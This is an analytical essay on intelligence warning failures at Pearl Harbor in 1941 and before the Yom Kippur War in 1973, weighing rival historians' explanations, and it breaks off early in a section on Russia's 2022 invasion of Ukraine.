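The best advance description of the attack came from two of the officers who would have to defend against it. Major General Frederick Martin commanded the Army's aircraft in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger commanded the Navy's patrol planes. In March 1941 they wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaiian waters without warning from American intelligence, and that a successful raid might prevent the fleet from taking the offensive in the western Pacific for a long time. They ranked air attack as the main threat. In August Martin added that the defenders could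 succeed only by finding the carriers before they launched their planes.

Their superiors knew of the study, but it described what Japan could do, not whether Japan would do it. When an Army board questioned the officers in 1944, Martin testified that he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than his commander had. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said that no intelligence had given him reason to expect one. The board, as excerpted in ibiblio's *Critical Period*, treated the contrast between these answers and the March estimate as damaging. The contrast is real, but an officer can plan for an attack and still think it unlikely in any given week.

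In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, cabled a rumour that Japan would make a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if there was trouble with the United States. ibiblio's *Index of Exhibits* lists both the cable and the memorandum in which Stark passed it to the fleet on 1 February. Naval intelligence did not believe the rumour, and the cable contained no date or plan that anyone could check.

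On 3 December the Navy told Kimmel that Japan had ordered its posts in Hong Kong, Singapore, Batavia, Manila, Washington and London to destroy most of their codes. Investigators after the war treated this as an unmistakable sign, but it was a clear sign only of war, which Kimmel already expected. Honolulu was not on the list, and four of the six cities were in the region where he thought the attack would come.

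The last signals arrived on the morning of the attack. At 6:40 the Navy confirmed an enemy submarine outside the harbour, but mishaps and delays kept such reports from Kimmel until after the attack. At 7:02 the officer on duty at the Army's radar mistook the incoming planes for American bombers. If he had recognised them, the defenders would have had 53 minutes' warning. Few of the Army's fighters could have taken off in that time, because they were on four hours' notice, but more gunners might have reached their guns.

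### How Hawaii applied the war warning

On 27 November Stark wrote to Kimmel, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." The rest of the text, in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, is more specific than its reputation suggests. Stark expected an aggressive move within days. He inferred from the number and equipment of the Japanese troops and the organisation of their naval forces that they would land in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya, or possibly Borneo. He ordered Kimmel to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment". On the same day General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, warned Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was possible at any moment. He told Short to carry out reconnaissance and any other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians or disclosing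 intent.

Kimmel and Short discussed Stark's warning and took it seriously. They concluded that Japan would attack in the western Pacific, as the warning implied. Washington did not expect an attack on Hawaii either.

Short prepared for sabotage. Part of Hawaii's population was of Japanese descent, other messages that week mentioned saboteurs, and an order not to alarm civilians made more sense for sabotage than for an air raid. His men parked their aircraft close together so that a few sentries could guard them, which also made them easier to bomb. Marshall had asked for a report, and Short replied that he had alerted his department "to prevent sabotage". He didn't mention reconnaissance, and apparently nobody in the War Department noticed. According to Dorn, Short thought the instruction to carry out reconnaissance was a mistake, because the Navy had taken over long-range patrols earlier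 that year and Marshall knew it.

Kimmel took "defensive deployment" to mean what he was already doing, and the Navy Department didn't object. He kept planes and submarines patrolling around Wake and Midway islands, and hunted for submarines outside Pearl Harbor. His battleships stayed in port with their bows towards the entrance, ready to leave, though getting several dozen warships through the narrow channel would have taken hours.

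Kimmel and Short were on cordial terms and thought it improper to pry into each other's business. Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols and apparently never asked. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, brought him the radio intelligence summary at 8:15 every morning, as Layton testified in ibiblio's *Proceedings of Joint Committee*. By 2 December Kimmel knew that the Navy had lost track of several Japanese carriers, but he did not tell Short, who might then have asked about the patrols.

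So the commanders in Hawaii believed the warning, and it still failed. Officers in Washington thought they had put Hawaii on guard, while officers in Hawaii were counting on Washington to tell them if Hawaii became a target. Kimmel and Short both acted on the warning, but they prepared for different kinds of attack from the one that came. The warning's details may have made this worse, because it listed likely targets, which gave anyone not on the list a reason to relax.

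### Wohlstetter's explanation

Roberta Wohlstetter worked through the 39 volumes of the congressional inquiry for *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She found that the United States had never before had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. She argued that it failed to anticipate the attack because there was too much irrelevant material, not because relevant material was missing. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes enough of her argument to reconstruct its steps.

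She begins with the noise around the signals that pointed to Pearl Harbor. Other signals suggested a Japanese move south or into Siberia, and Washington was also receiving many reports from the war in Europe. Before the event, she writes, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The request for ship positions could have meant that Japan was planning an air raid, that it wanted to know when the fleet sailed, or that a clerk in Tokyo was being thorough.

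Nobody had all the signals at once. The Army and Navy each collected and guarded their own, and within the Navy, War Plans and Intelligence were rivals. The few people allowed to see Magic read each batch briefly and handed it back, so they could not compare messages side by side. Each assumed that the other readers were reaching the same conclusions. Nobody was therefore responsible for noticing that the grid of the harbour, the missing carriers and the March study might be connected.

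Officials in Washington also missed the warnings because of what they expected. People attend to signals that support what they already believe about the enemy, and these officials believed Japan would move south. They also had a low opinion of Japanese forces. American experts thought an aerial torpedo needed about 60 feet of water, and Pearl Harbor was 30 to 40 feet deep. The Japanese perfected a torpedo that worked in shallow water only shortly before the attack. American planners did not grasp how much risk Japan would accept, either. None of the last estimates of Japan's targets included Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter asks why people who could list the British and Dutch targets so accurately did not expect a specific danger to themselves.

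Earlier alarms had also weakened the response to new warnings. Hawaii had gone on alert on 17 June 1940, and again on 25 July and 16 October 1941. An analyst who predicted the raid in November could not have been sure it would happen, because Japan did not make its final decision until very late and could still have recalled the ships.

This explanation does not require anyone to have been malicious or foolish. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure "cumulative, widespread, and rather drearily familiar" (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He thought that governments were in less danger from misreading signals than from "a poverty of expectations" (quoted in Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*). Wohlstetter did not think better intelligence would solve the problem, and concluded that governments must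 accept uncertainty and make plans that work without certain warning. L. B. Kirkpatrick of the CIA, who reviewed her book, agreed about uncertainty but thought that the post-war intelligence services had removed many of the weaknesses she described.

### Was the evidence there at all?

Kahn rejects the claim that the relevant material was available. The failure, he writes, was "not of analysis, but of collection". He grants that many intercepts showed that war was likely, but argues that nobody could have deduced from this that Japan would raid the country's best-defended naval base on a Sunday. To predict that, the United States would have needed spies in Japanese government offices, regular flights over the Japanese fleet, ships off Japan to pick up naval radio traffic, and a much larger staff of codebreakers to work on it. It would have had to begin years earlier.

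He is right about the decisive information. Wohlstetter concedes that decision-makers had neither the full list of targets nor the exact date and hour, which is most of what a specific warning would contain. American codebreakers did much better before the battle of Midway the following June, when they could read enough Japanese naval traffic. But some information was lost between collection and analysis. Dorn notes that Washington had too few codebreakers and linguists to handle all the intercepted traffic and gave diplomatic messages priority over military ones. The Americans had the consulate's report of 6 December before the attack but had not translated it.

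Kahn's argument also depends on what the evidence was supposed to justify. It was perhaps enough to justify flying patrols to the north, but not to predict that Japan would bomb Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Wohlstetter's argument is strongest on the question of patrols, because she explains well why officers who thought a raid possible in March did so little about it in December.

Kahn argues that American leaders gave the possibility so little weight because they held a condescending, racist view of the Japanese and could not understand Tokyo's conviction that war was the only way to preserve its empire. *Pearl Harbor*, Northridge's essay for CIA officers, also points to national stereotypes and wishful thinking. The raid was a terrible idea for Japan, and the Americans, like Stalin, had trouble believing that an enemy would make such a large mistake.

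### The case against the commanders and against Washington

Other writers think that explaining the failure by signals and noise excuses people too easily. Gordon Prange, who spent 37 years on the subject, assigned much of the immediate blame to Kimmel and Short, and the first official inquiry accused them of "dereliction of duty". Later investigations preferred "errors of judgment", and Dorn agrees. Kimmel did not have enough planes for what he considered proper reconnaissance, a sustained search of all 360 degrees around Hawaii. Dorn argues that he could still have searched some sectors and posted cruisers and destroyers as pickets. This might not have found the carriers or stopped the raid, but a higher level of alert could have reduced the losses. The Army's batteries did not fire during the first wave, and only four of its fighters got into the air.

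The charge against Washington is that it withheld information and did not check what its orders had produced. Nobody told Kimmel about the grid of the harbour. Kahn calls this omission wrong, though he thinks most of the diplomatic intercepts would not have helped Kimmel and that sending them would have put the source at risk. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack concluded that supervisors "cannot safely take anything for granted in the alerting of subordinates", a lesson that fits the handling of Short's reply rather well. U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor* places the error higher up, in a strategy that relied on bombers in the Philippines to deter Japan. It argues that the myth of the sleeping commanders has distracted attention from a diplomatic and strategic miscalculation.

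Dorn concludes that responsibility should be widely shared, but that Kimmel and Short were still accountable for their part. This seems fair, since they could have done better by taking an extra precaution or two, which didn't require foreseeing the raid.

A few writers have claimed that Roosevelt knew of the attack and let it happen. John Toland argued this in *Infamy*, partly on the evidence of two men who believed they had picked up radio signals from the approaching fleet. Kahn answers that, according to all the Japanese sources, the fleet sent no radio signals and used flags and signal lamps instead. The motive does not make sense either. Roosevelt regarded Germany as the greater threat, and war with Japan did not guarantee war with Germany. An attack on a prepared fleet would have united the country just as well, without the loss of the battleships. A conspiracy could also have collapsed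 if one lieutenant had taken the radar report seriously.

### A model of the analyst's decision

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell ask what an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division should have done with the information available at the time. Their analyst tries to track the Japanese carriers in half-day steps from 27 November. She does not know where the carriers are, which of six targets they are heading for, or whether their orders are to go at once or to take their time. The last report, on 26 November, placed them in home waters, and they kept radio silence after that.

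The analyst starts from prior probabilities, her estimates before the new signals come in, reconstructed from memoranda of the period. After the diplomatic breakdown and reports of Japanese task forces forming, she gives Manila Bay an 85.5 per cent probability of being the carriers' target and Oahu 9.5 per cent.

Radio silence then changes the estimates. The calculation uses assumed chances of hearing nothing in any half-day when the listening stations are working: 0.8 if the carriers are in home waters or the empty ocean, and 0.5 if they are near a likely target. Each silent half-day is therefore about 1.6 times as probable if the carriers are far from any target as if they are close to one. A fleet ordered straight to Manila would soon be close, while one bound for Hawaii would still be crossing empty ocean. So as the silence continues, an immediate attack on Manila becomes less likely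 and an immediate attack on Oahu more likely. Naval intelligence had taken the same silence as a sign that the carriers were in port.

Whether to warn depends on costs as well as probabilities. Leaving out some detail, the analyst compares alerts by their expected cost:

expected cost of an alert = q + p × V

Here q is the loss from responding to the alert, such as missed training, V is the loss from an attack that finds the target unprepared, and p is the probability that the carriers arrive before the response is complete. For Oahu the response takes two days. She calculates the expected loss for each target, both for an alert now and for an alert at each later time. She discounts future losses by 1.5 per cent a day because American commanders wanted time to reinforce the Philippines. The discount favours waiting, but p rises if she waits too long. If an alert now has the smallest expected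 loss, she gives it. Otherwise she waits half a day for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

The model issues an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the probability of a raid is too small to show on the paper's graph. Even on 6 December it puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 per cent. It issues the alert because the loss would be so large. The model sets the loss from an attack on Oahu (V) at 1 and the cost of an alert (q) at 0.00001. On 5 December it puts the chance of an attack within four days at about 0.5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 0.005, or 500 times the cost of the alert. Oahu was never the most probable target, so an analyst who warned only of the most probable target would not have mentioned it.

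This usefully corrects the idea that a warning has to be probable before anyone should act on it. But the date of 2 December deserves little weight. The paper cites no record of how the American chiefs compared these costs, and by its own account its figures for costs and lead times rest only on a "sense of history". With a ratio of 100,000 to one, almost any chance of a raid justifies an alert. The model also treats war as certain, so an alert can be premature but never false, and it leaves out the trust lost through premature alerts. Hawaii had already had three alerts in about eighteen months. The calculation also can't reveal that a prior probability is badly wrong. The analyst who starts out convinced that the carriers are going to Manila still thinks so, by a wide margin, on the eve of the attack.

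Blum and Paté-Cornell also assume that the commander shares the analyst's view of the costs and carries out the planned response. That was not certain in Hawaii. But their model has a separate alert for each target, with its own response, and such an alert would have had to name Oahu. Short would have been very unlikely to respond to it by guarding his aircraft against saboteurs.

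## Israel and the "Concept", 1973

Before Pearl Harbor, American leaders expected war but didn't know where it would begin. Israel's leaders in 1973 knew where Egypt and Syria would attack if war came, and had the details of Egypt's plan, but they did not expect a war that autumn. Egypt wanted to regain the Sinai peninsula and Syria the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had taken in 1967. They attacked at two in the afternoon on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the failure, puts Israel's dead in the war at 2,656.

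Israel depended heavily on warning because about four-fifths of its soldiers were reservists, who needed at least two days to mobilise and reach the front. Along the Suez Canal, 450 men held 16 small forts, with one armoured division behind them. In 1972, military intelligence had promised in writing that it would probably give five or six days' notice of an attack. No other organisation could check this promise, because the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran spies but had no authority to challenge the army's estimates.

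### What the Concept claimed

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), described the Concept in two parts. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force. Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. If both parts were true, Israel could judge the danger on both fronts by watching which aircraft Egypt acquired.

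The belief about Egypt came from a very good source, Ashraf Marwan, who was President Gamal Abdel Nasser's son-in-law and later a close aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Around 1970 Marwan offered his services to the Mossad in London. He gave it the Egyptian army's order of battle, its plans for crossing the canal and the minutes of Nasser's meetings in the Kremlin. According to Brookings, he reported that Sadat would not attack unless other Arab states joined him and he could counter Israel's air superiority, which Sadat thought required long-range aircraft and Scud missiles. Egypt massed troops at the canal in 1971 and 1972 but did not attack, as the Concept predicted.

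Israelis added their own broader belief that the Arabs would not start a war because they would lose it. Marwan's reports did not establish this. The belief assumed that a government fights only when it expects to win on the battlefield, but Sadat had other reasons to fight.

### How the Concept went out of date

During 1972 Sadat stopped waiting for the bombers and decided on a limited war. His army would cross the canal and hold a strip of Sinai to force negotiations over the rest. He needed only to keep Israeli aircraft away from the crossing, and the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles he already had could do that. After April 1973 Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now thought the missiles gave enough cover for an advance of five miles. In August the Soviet Union also delivered a brigade of Scuds, so Egypt partly met even the old conditions.

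Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later said that he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied this. In any case, Zeira's analysts kept assessing whether Egypt could win a large war, even though Sadat only needed to survive a small one.

Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, borrows the political scientist Klaus Knorr's distinction between "technical" surprise, when an enemy hides something the victim would have thought quite possible, and "behavioural" surprise, when the enemy does something that contradicts the victim's expectations. Behavioural surprise can happen because the enemy is irrational, or because the expectations were never realistic or have gone out of date. Shlaim attributes the 1973 surprise to outdated expectations. The Concept's successes in 1971 and 1972 were therefore less reassuring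 than they looked, since they came mostly from a policy that Sadat had dropped.

### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Marwan sent the Mossad the code word for imminent war. He told Zamir in London that Egypt would attack in mid-May and that Algerian and Libyan aircraft were deploying to support it. These were the long-range aircraft Sadat had wanted, so the warning fitted even the Concept. Zeira and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, nevertheless told the cabinet that an attack was very unlikely. Chief of staff David Elazar, defence minister Moshe Dayan and Zamir were more worried. The army called up some reservists and moved a few units forward, and May passed without a war.

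The alert took reservists away from their jobs for no benefit, but it did more lasting damage to the reputations of the people who had called for it. *From Groupthink to Polythink in the Yom Kippur Decisions of 1973* (Mintz and Schneiderman, 2017) argues that the episode greatly strengthened Zeira's reputation, because he had been right when the chief of staff, the defence minister and the head of the Mossad were all wrong. They found it harder to contradict him in October.

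Zeira's success in May proved less than it seemed to. Dayan later recalled that when the Arabs did not attack, the usual explanation was that Sadat had changed his mind at the last minute. If that was true in May, Zeira had been lucky. When the Egyptian exercise ended that month, the anti-aircraft missiles and much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal instead of going back to their bases, so Egypt would have less to move the next time.

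### King Hussein's visit

On the evening of 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see the prime minister, Golda Meir. Jordan and Israel were formally at war, but he had met Israeli leaders for years. Hussein had just come from a summit with Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, and had an agent in the Syrian army. He told Meir that Syrian forces were in "pre-jump positions", ready to attack on order. When she asked whether Egypt would join them, he answered, "I think they will cooperate."

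Israeli newspapers later reported this as an explicit warning of the October attack, while Hussein, who did not want to look like a traitor, claimed to have known nothing. Brookings, relying on Israeli and Jordanian accounts published since Hussein's death, places the truth in between. The warning was specific about Syria but gave no date. Hussein didn't know the date, which Sadat and Assad had probably not settled yet.

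Meir telephoned Dayan around midnight, and Dayan promised to reinforce the Golan. The next day Dayan discussed Hussein's warning with Zeira and Shalev, who dismissed it as vague and probably guesswork. Dayan agreed that Hussein was exaggerating. Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk in military intelligence, had listened to Hussein's conversation with Meir from a back room. He told Shalev that the warning meant war with both Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist. Dayan visited the Golan and sent some tanks. Meir left for Europe on the 26th and did not return until late on 2 October.

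On 30 September the CIA passed on a fuller version, reporting that three Syrian infantry divisions and two armoured ones were ready to attack at twilight. The Israelis told the Americans not to worry. The report added detail but was not an independent source, because its information came from Hussein's agent in Syria.

### Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers

Egypt announced an exercise at the canal for 1 to 7 October. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence section of Israel's Southern Command, wrote papers on 1 and 3 October arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior, David Gedaliah, fully accepted the Concept and did not pass the papers up, so they did not reach Zeira or Meir before the attack.

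Other officers close to the front had similar worries. Northern Command's intelligence chief, who was watching the Syrian build-up, and his counterpart in the navy, who was watching Egyptian ships, both concluded that these were preparations for war. They saw less of the secret material than headquarters did, and Northern Command's chief did not even know about Hussein's visit. This may have helped them, because they relied more on what the enemy's forces were doing and less on reports of what Sadat had once said. Officers could also be punished for dissent. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes commission records about an intelligence officer whose superiors reprimanded him for predicting a Syrian attack.

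Zeira had seen Egyptian troops mass in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes him telling the commission that an analyst who sees this for the fourth time takes it "as data of a drill". This defence has some merit, because most of the Egyptian army also believed it was on exercise. When the Israelis questioned about 4,000 prisoners after the war, they found 95 per cent had learned of the attack only on the morning it began.

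### Shalev's briefing on 3 October

Meir met her senior security advisers at her home on 3 October. Zeira was ill, so Shalev spoke for military intelligence, and nobody had invited Zamir. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the Golan, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev said that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing 13 aircraft in an air battle on 13 September. He reminded Meir that his service had been right in May. At the end she shook his hand and thanked him for calming her.

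Each explanation was plausible, but Shalev dealt with the two armies separately. According to the Concept, Syria would attack only together with Egypt, so an analyst who believed it should have feared a simultaneous build-up on both fronts above all. Military intelligence could have used the Concept as a test for war, but it used the Concept's claim about Egypt to dismiss the evidence from Syria.

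### The Soviet families

Sadat and Assad told the Soviet ambassadors on 4 October that war was imminent. Soviet transport aircraft then began flying out the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers. The Soviet Union had no reason to evacuate families because of an exercise, and certainly not from both countries at once. Israel also intercepted a message from the Iraqi embassy in Moscow reporting that the Soviets were leaving because they expected Egypt and Syria to attack.

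Military intelligence suggested that the Soviets were leaving because they feared an Israeli attack. Zeira later testified that the departure had troubled him because he could not explain it properly. But he delayed sending out the Iraqi message, according to research by Bar-Joseph that Mintz and Schneiderman cite. On 5 October, his service's 43-paragraph appraisal still gave war a "low probability", and Zeira told Dayan, "I don't think we are going to war."

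The American view seemed to support Zeira. On the morning of 6 October he reassured his colleagues that the Americans saw no sign of war. But James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary, later described American thinking as "the Israelis know best". Zeira was treating a view based on his own estimate as independent support for it.

### Marwan's last message

Early on 5 October Marwan called the Mossad's London station and again used the code word for war. Zamir flew to London and met him late that evening. Marwan did not know the exact time of the attack. A friend had told him that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya, and he knew from the war plans that an attack would follow within a day, at six in the evening. He said Sadat could still stop the attack if circumstances changed. Zamir telephoned Israel at 3:40 a.m. on 6 October.

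Mintz and Schneiderman use the transcripts of two meetings that morning to show how differently people took the same message. Elazar was certain that war would begin that day, and asked for about 200,000 reservists and a preemptive air strike. Zeira thought Sadat would probably back off, and cited Marwan's own reservation. Dayan did not want to mobilise the whole army based on a message from Zamir. He also feared that the world would call Israel the aggressor and that Israel would lose American support. He first suggested 20,000 to 30,000 men and later 50,000 to 60,000.

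Meir was not sure that war was coming either, but she reasoned that Israel had to be in the best position if it did, and that nobody abroad could count exactly how many men it had called up. She rejected the air strike and approved calling up 100,000 to 120,000 reservists. Her decision, much like the one in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor, was about the consequences of being wrong, and she could make it without settling whether Zeira or Elazar was right. But it came very late. Elazar and Dayan had failed to agree at a quarter to six, and waiting for Meir to decide delayed the call-up by about two hours. The attack then came four hours earlier than Marwan had said.

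### Zeira, Meir and Dayan

Zeira assessed most of the warnings, and he rated war "low probability" almost until it began. His service was admired, and Meir believed him when he told her the warnings did not mean war. She told the Agranat Commission that she could not have opposed the head of military intelligence or the chief of staff. "They were the experts and I was a civilian," she said after the war, according to her military secretary.

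Dayan had more military experience than Zeira and did not depend on him in the same way. He thought little of Arab armies, but he had expected war in the spring, and he sent tanks to the Golan in September. The historian Yigal Kipnis suggests another reason why Dayan doubted in October that war was coming. The United States was secretly trying to arrange talks between Egypt and Israel, and Dayan may have thought that Sadat would wait for them. Meir, Dayan and one other minister knew about this effort, but Elazar and Zeira did not, so if Kipnis is right, Dayan's advisers could not correct part of his reasoning.

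### The listening devices

Zeira's "special measures" were eavesdropping devices that Israel had secretly placed inside Egypt. Many of the details have not been made public. In 1972 the head of the signals intelligence unit had assured Meir that the devices would give warning of an attack. Zeira described them to the commission as his insurance in case the analysts were wrong, and he expected them to show it if the Concept was false.

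This was sensible, because it gave him a way to find out if he was mistaken. But apart from a trial of a few hours in the last days before the war, he left the devices switched off, apparently because using them risked exposing them and he did not think war was close. He was therefore relying on the Concept to decide whether to test it. The Agranat Commission attributed his "exaggerated caution" to the same belief.

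Bar-Joseph argues that Elazar and Dayan thought the devices were running. Zeira had led them to believe this, and that the devices had picked up nothing unusual. Elazar and Dayan would have taken the silence as fairly strong evidence that Egypt was only conducting an exercise. According to Siman-Tov, Zeira explained that he did not pass his own responsibilities on to his superiors. This might justify making the decision alone, but it doesn't justify letting them believe the devices were on.

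Raz gives a rival account in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*. He agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled his superiors, but doubts that Dayan was deceived. He argues that Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first, so that the war would end with a new defensive line and a new political situation, and that Dayan did not need to know the hour of the attack for this. The theory fits Dayan's opposition to a large call-up on the morning of the attack, but does not fit his later behaviour well, since by 7 October he was close to a breakdown and talking about the destruction of the state. Dayan could have been shocked by a war he half wanted, but the theory needs direct evidence that someone told him the devices were off.

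### Was Marwan a double agent?

In *Uri Bar-Joseph on the Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel*, Bar-Joseph told Smith that Zeira claimed in his 1993 memoirs that Marwan, the Mossad's great source, had really been working for Egypt. Zeira had an interest in this theory, because it shifted much of the blame to the Mossad, but other people have reached the same conclusion. In September 2025 the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation based on unpublished intelligence files, which Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy* summarises. According to the investigation, from late August Marwan attended the meetings at which Sadat and Assad planned the war and chose the date, but he gave the Israelis other dates or told them that there would be no war, and his final warning was vague and late. Shlomo Gazit, who rebuilt military intelligence after 1973, called him the "central cog" of the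 Egyptian deception in remarks released after Gazit's death. An essay published by ICGS also concludes that Marwan was more likely a double agent, and names a former head of the military desk in the Egypt branch among those who thought he was.

The Mossad called the newspaper's findings baseless. In 2023, when the agency released material on Marwan, its chief, David Barnea, had already denied that he was a double agent, as Middle East Eye's *Israel* reports. Bar-Joseph's *A Question of Loyalty* examines the arguments that Marwan was a double agent and rejects them, and a CIA reviewer found the case in Bar-Joseph's book on Marwan convincing. Brookings also thinks Marwan was genuine, and adds that the Mossad's own counter-intelligence checks repeatedly supported that view.

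Marwan's error about the hour of the attack is weak evidence that he was deceiving Israel. Egypt had long planned to attack at six in the evening, and Brookings reports that Egypt and Syria agreed on two in the afternoon only on 3 October, so Marwan could honestly have given the older time. It is also hard to see why Egypt would end a deception with a warning some ten hours before the attack, since that warning set off the call-up of Israel's reserves. Egypt might have wanted to protect his credibility for later, but that would have put its own invasion and Syria's at great risk. Marwan looks genuine, though a reliable record that he attended the planning meetings would change this judgment.

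The dispute has limited bearing on how to judge Zeira. If Marwan was honest, Zeira should have paid more attention to his warnings. If Marwan was a plant, the Concept was also suspect, because so much of it came from what Marwan had said about Sadat's conditions for war.

### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission had five members, including the president of the Supreme Court, Shimon Agranat, and two former chiefs of staff. Its interim report of April 1974 gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts had clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete. Zeira had no grounds for his absolute promise of enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves. His service had received numerous warnings in the last days before the war but interpreted them all as signs of an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria.

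Because the army trusted the promise of warning, nobody had prepared a detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise. Such a plan would have made Zeira's error much less dangerous. A decade earlier, Wohlstetter had recommended planning for uncertain warning.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts. It described Zeira as an officer of outstanding intellectual ability who was too ready to act as the final arbiter of intelligence. He had held his post for only about a year and had inherited the Concept, while Shalev had run research since 1967. Shalev testified that he had been willing to reconsider the Concept from time to time, but the commission found his assessments never departed from it. It said Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and a large one by the morning of 5 October,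 even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

The Agranat Commission cleared Dayan on the ground that a reasonable defence minister did not have to order more than the General Staff and the head of intelligence recommended. It praised Meir for her decision on the last morning. JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report* recorded a widespread view among Israelis that Elazar was a scapegoat, and JTA's *Behind the Headlines* reported criticism that the commission had whitewashed the politicians. The commission had considered only the ministers' direct responsibility and declined to judge their responsibility to parliament.

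The critics had a point, because Elazar had relied on Zeira's estimate too. The commission expected him to judge the threat by the tanks and guns at the front instead, but did not expect the same of Dayan, a former chief of staff who also knew about the build-up. Meir, who had no military training, is easier to excuse. Shlaim, by contrast, thinks the commission dwelt on the signals that proved right and paid too little attention to the many that pointed the other way, including those that Egypt and Syria had planted.

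### Why the Concept survived the evidence

Shlaim himself attributes the failure to both perception and organisation. An organisation can strengthen its officials' attachment to a theory by choosing people and reports that agree with its policy. In Israel a single service produced every national estimate, so nobody of equal standing could challenge its conclusions. Shlaim also blames political leaders for dominating the intelligence officers, whose estimates came to reflect the leaders' assumptions. Deception made the errors more likely. For example, Egypt welcomed American peace efforts that September, and a Lebanese newspaper carried planted stories about Egypt's Soviet equipment falling into disrepair.

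Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski put more weight on individuals. They argue that Zeira and the head of his Egyptian branch, Yona Bandman, had a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for a firm answer and a dislike of ambiguity. People with this need settle on an answer early and resist reopening the question. The commission's description of Zeira fits this account, but such traits are easy to find in hindsight, and his character cannot explain why the service held the Concept before he arrived.

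*Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (Levy and Bar-Joseph, 2009) argues that scholars have concentrated too much on honest mistakes and neglected deliberate acts by intelligence officers. The devices and the delayed Iraqi message are the main evidence of such acts in 1973. Zeira may have deliberately withheld information because he was sure there would be no war and did not want to alarm his superiors over nothing. If so, he misled them about how carefully he had checked, even though his mistake about Egypt was honest.

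Another common explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close group keeping their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. Mintz and Schneiderman accept that it describes Israeli decisions up to the evening of 5 October, but show that it does not describe the following morning, when the group was so divided that it lost valuable time. Their evidence for that morning is good because it comes from transcripts. For the earlier period they rely mostly on previous studies, which there is reason to doubt. The same people had openly disagreed with Zeira in the spring. In October, most of the officers who thought war likely were not in the meetings, and some of their papers never reached the group. Meir and her ministers may have agreed simply because they all relied on the same estimate.

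Several kinds of evidence could distinguish these explanations. Diaries or notes showing that ministers and generals had unvoiced doubts before 5 October would support groupthink. The case for deliberate withholding depends on the devices' operating records and on exactly what Zeira said when Elazar or Dayan asked about them. A need for closure should have made Zeira impatient with all further information, whereas an officer protecting his estimate would have passed on reassuring reports promptly and held back only the alarming ones. The timing of his other reports could show which he did.

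Israeli intelligence had misread Egypt's intentions before Zeira was in charge. It gave no warning when Egyptian forces deployed near the border in 1960, and it misjudged Egypt again during the crisis that led to the 1967 war. This suggests that the tendency to trust a theory about Egyptian intentions predated Zeira. The monopoly on estimates is not a complete explanation either, since Israel ended it on paper after 1973 and was still surprised in 2023. Zeira's character seems to have mattered most in his handling of the devices, because another officer with the same theory and monopoly could have switched them on, or at least told Elazar that they were off.

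## Ukraine and western Europe, 2022

In 1973 most warnings reached Israel's leaders through an intelligence service that did not believe them. In the winter of 2021–22 American and British officials warned presidents, ministers and intelligence chiefs across Europe directly, and shared much of what they knew. Most of those they warned still did not believe that Russia would try to conquer Ukraine. The fullest account, a Guardian article from February 2026 that the Taipei Times reprinted, draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, many of them anonymous and some with reputations to defend.

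### November 2021 to February 2022

Russia first massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced that its exercises were over. Most of the soldiers returned to base, but American intelligence noticed that some troops and equipment stayed near the border, which would speed up a later mobilisation, according to The Intercept (2022). Egypt had done much the same at the Suez Canal in May 1973. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) reports that about 90,000 Russian troops were near the border again by early November.

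The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, sent Kyiv memos expressing alarm at the end of October. President Joe Biden then sent William Burns, the CIA director, to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin about the consequences of an invasion. Putin, who was at his Black Sea residence and would speak only by telephone, ignored the warning and complained about an American warship. When Biden asked afterwards whether Putin was going to invade, Burns said yes. Two American officials flew on from Moscow to Kyiv and told two senior Ukrainians that this was not a normal warning, but the Ukrainians looked sceptical.

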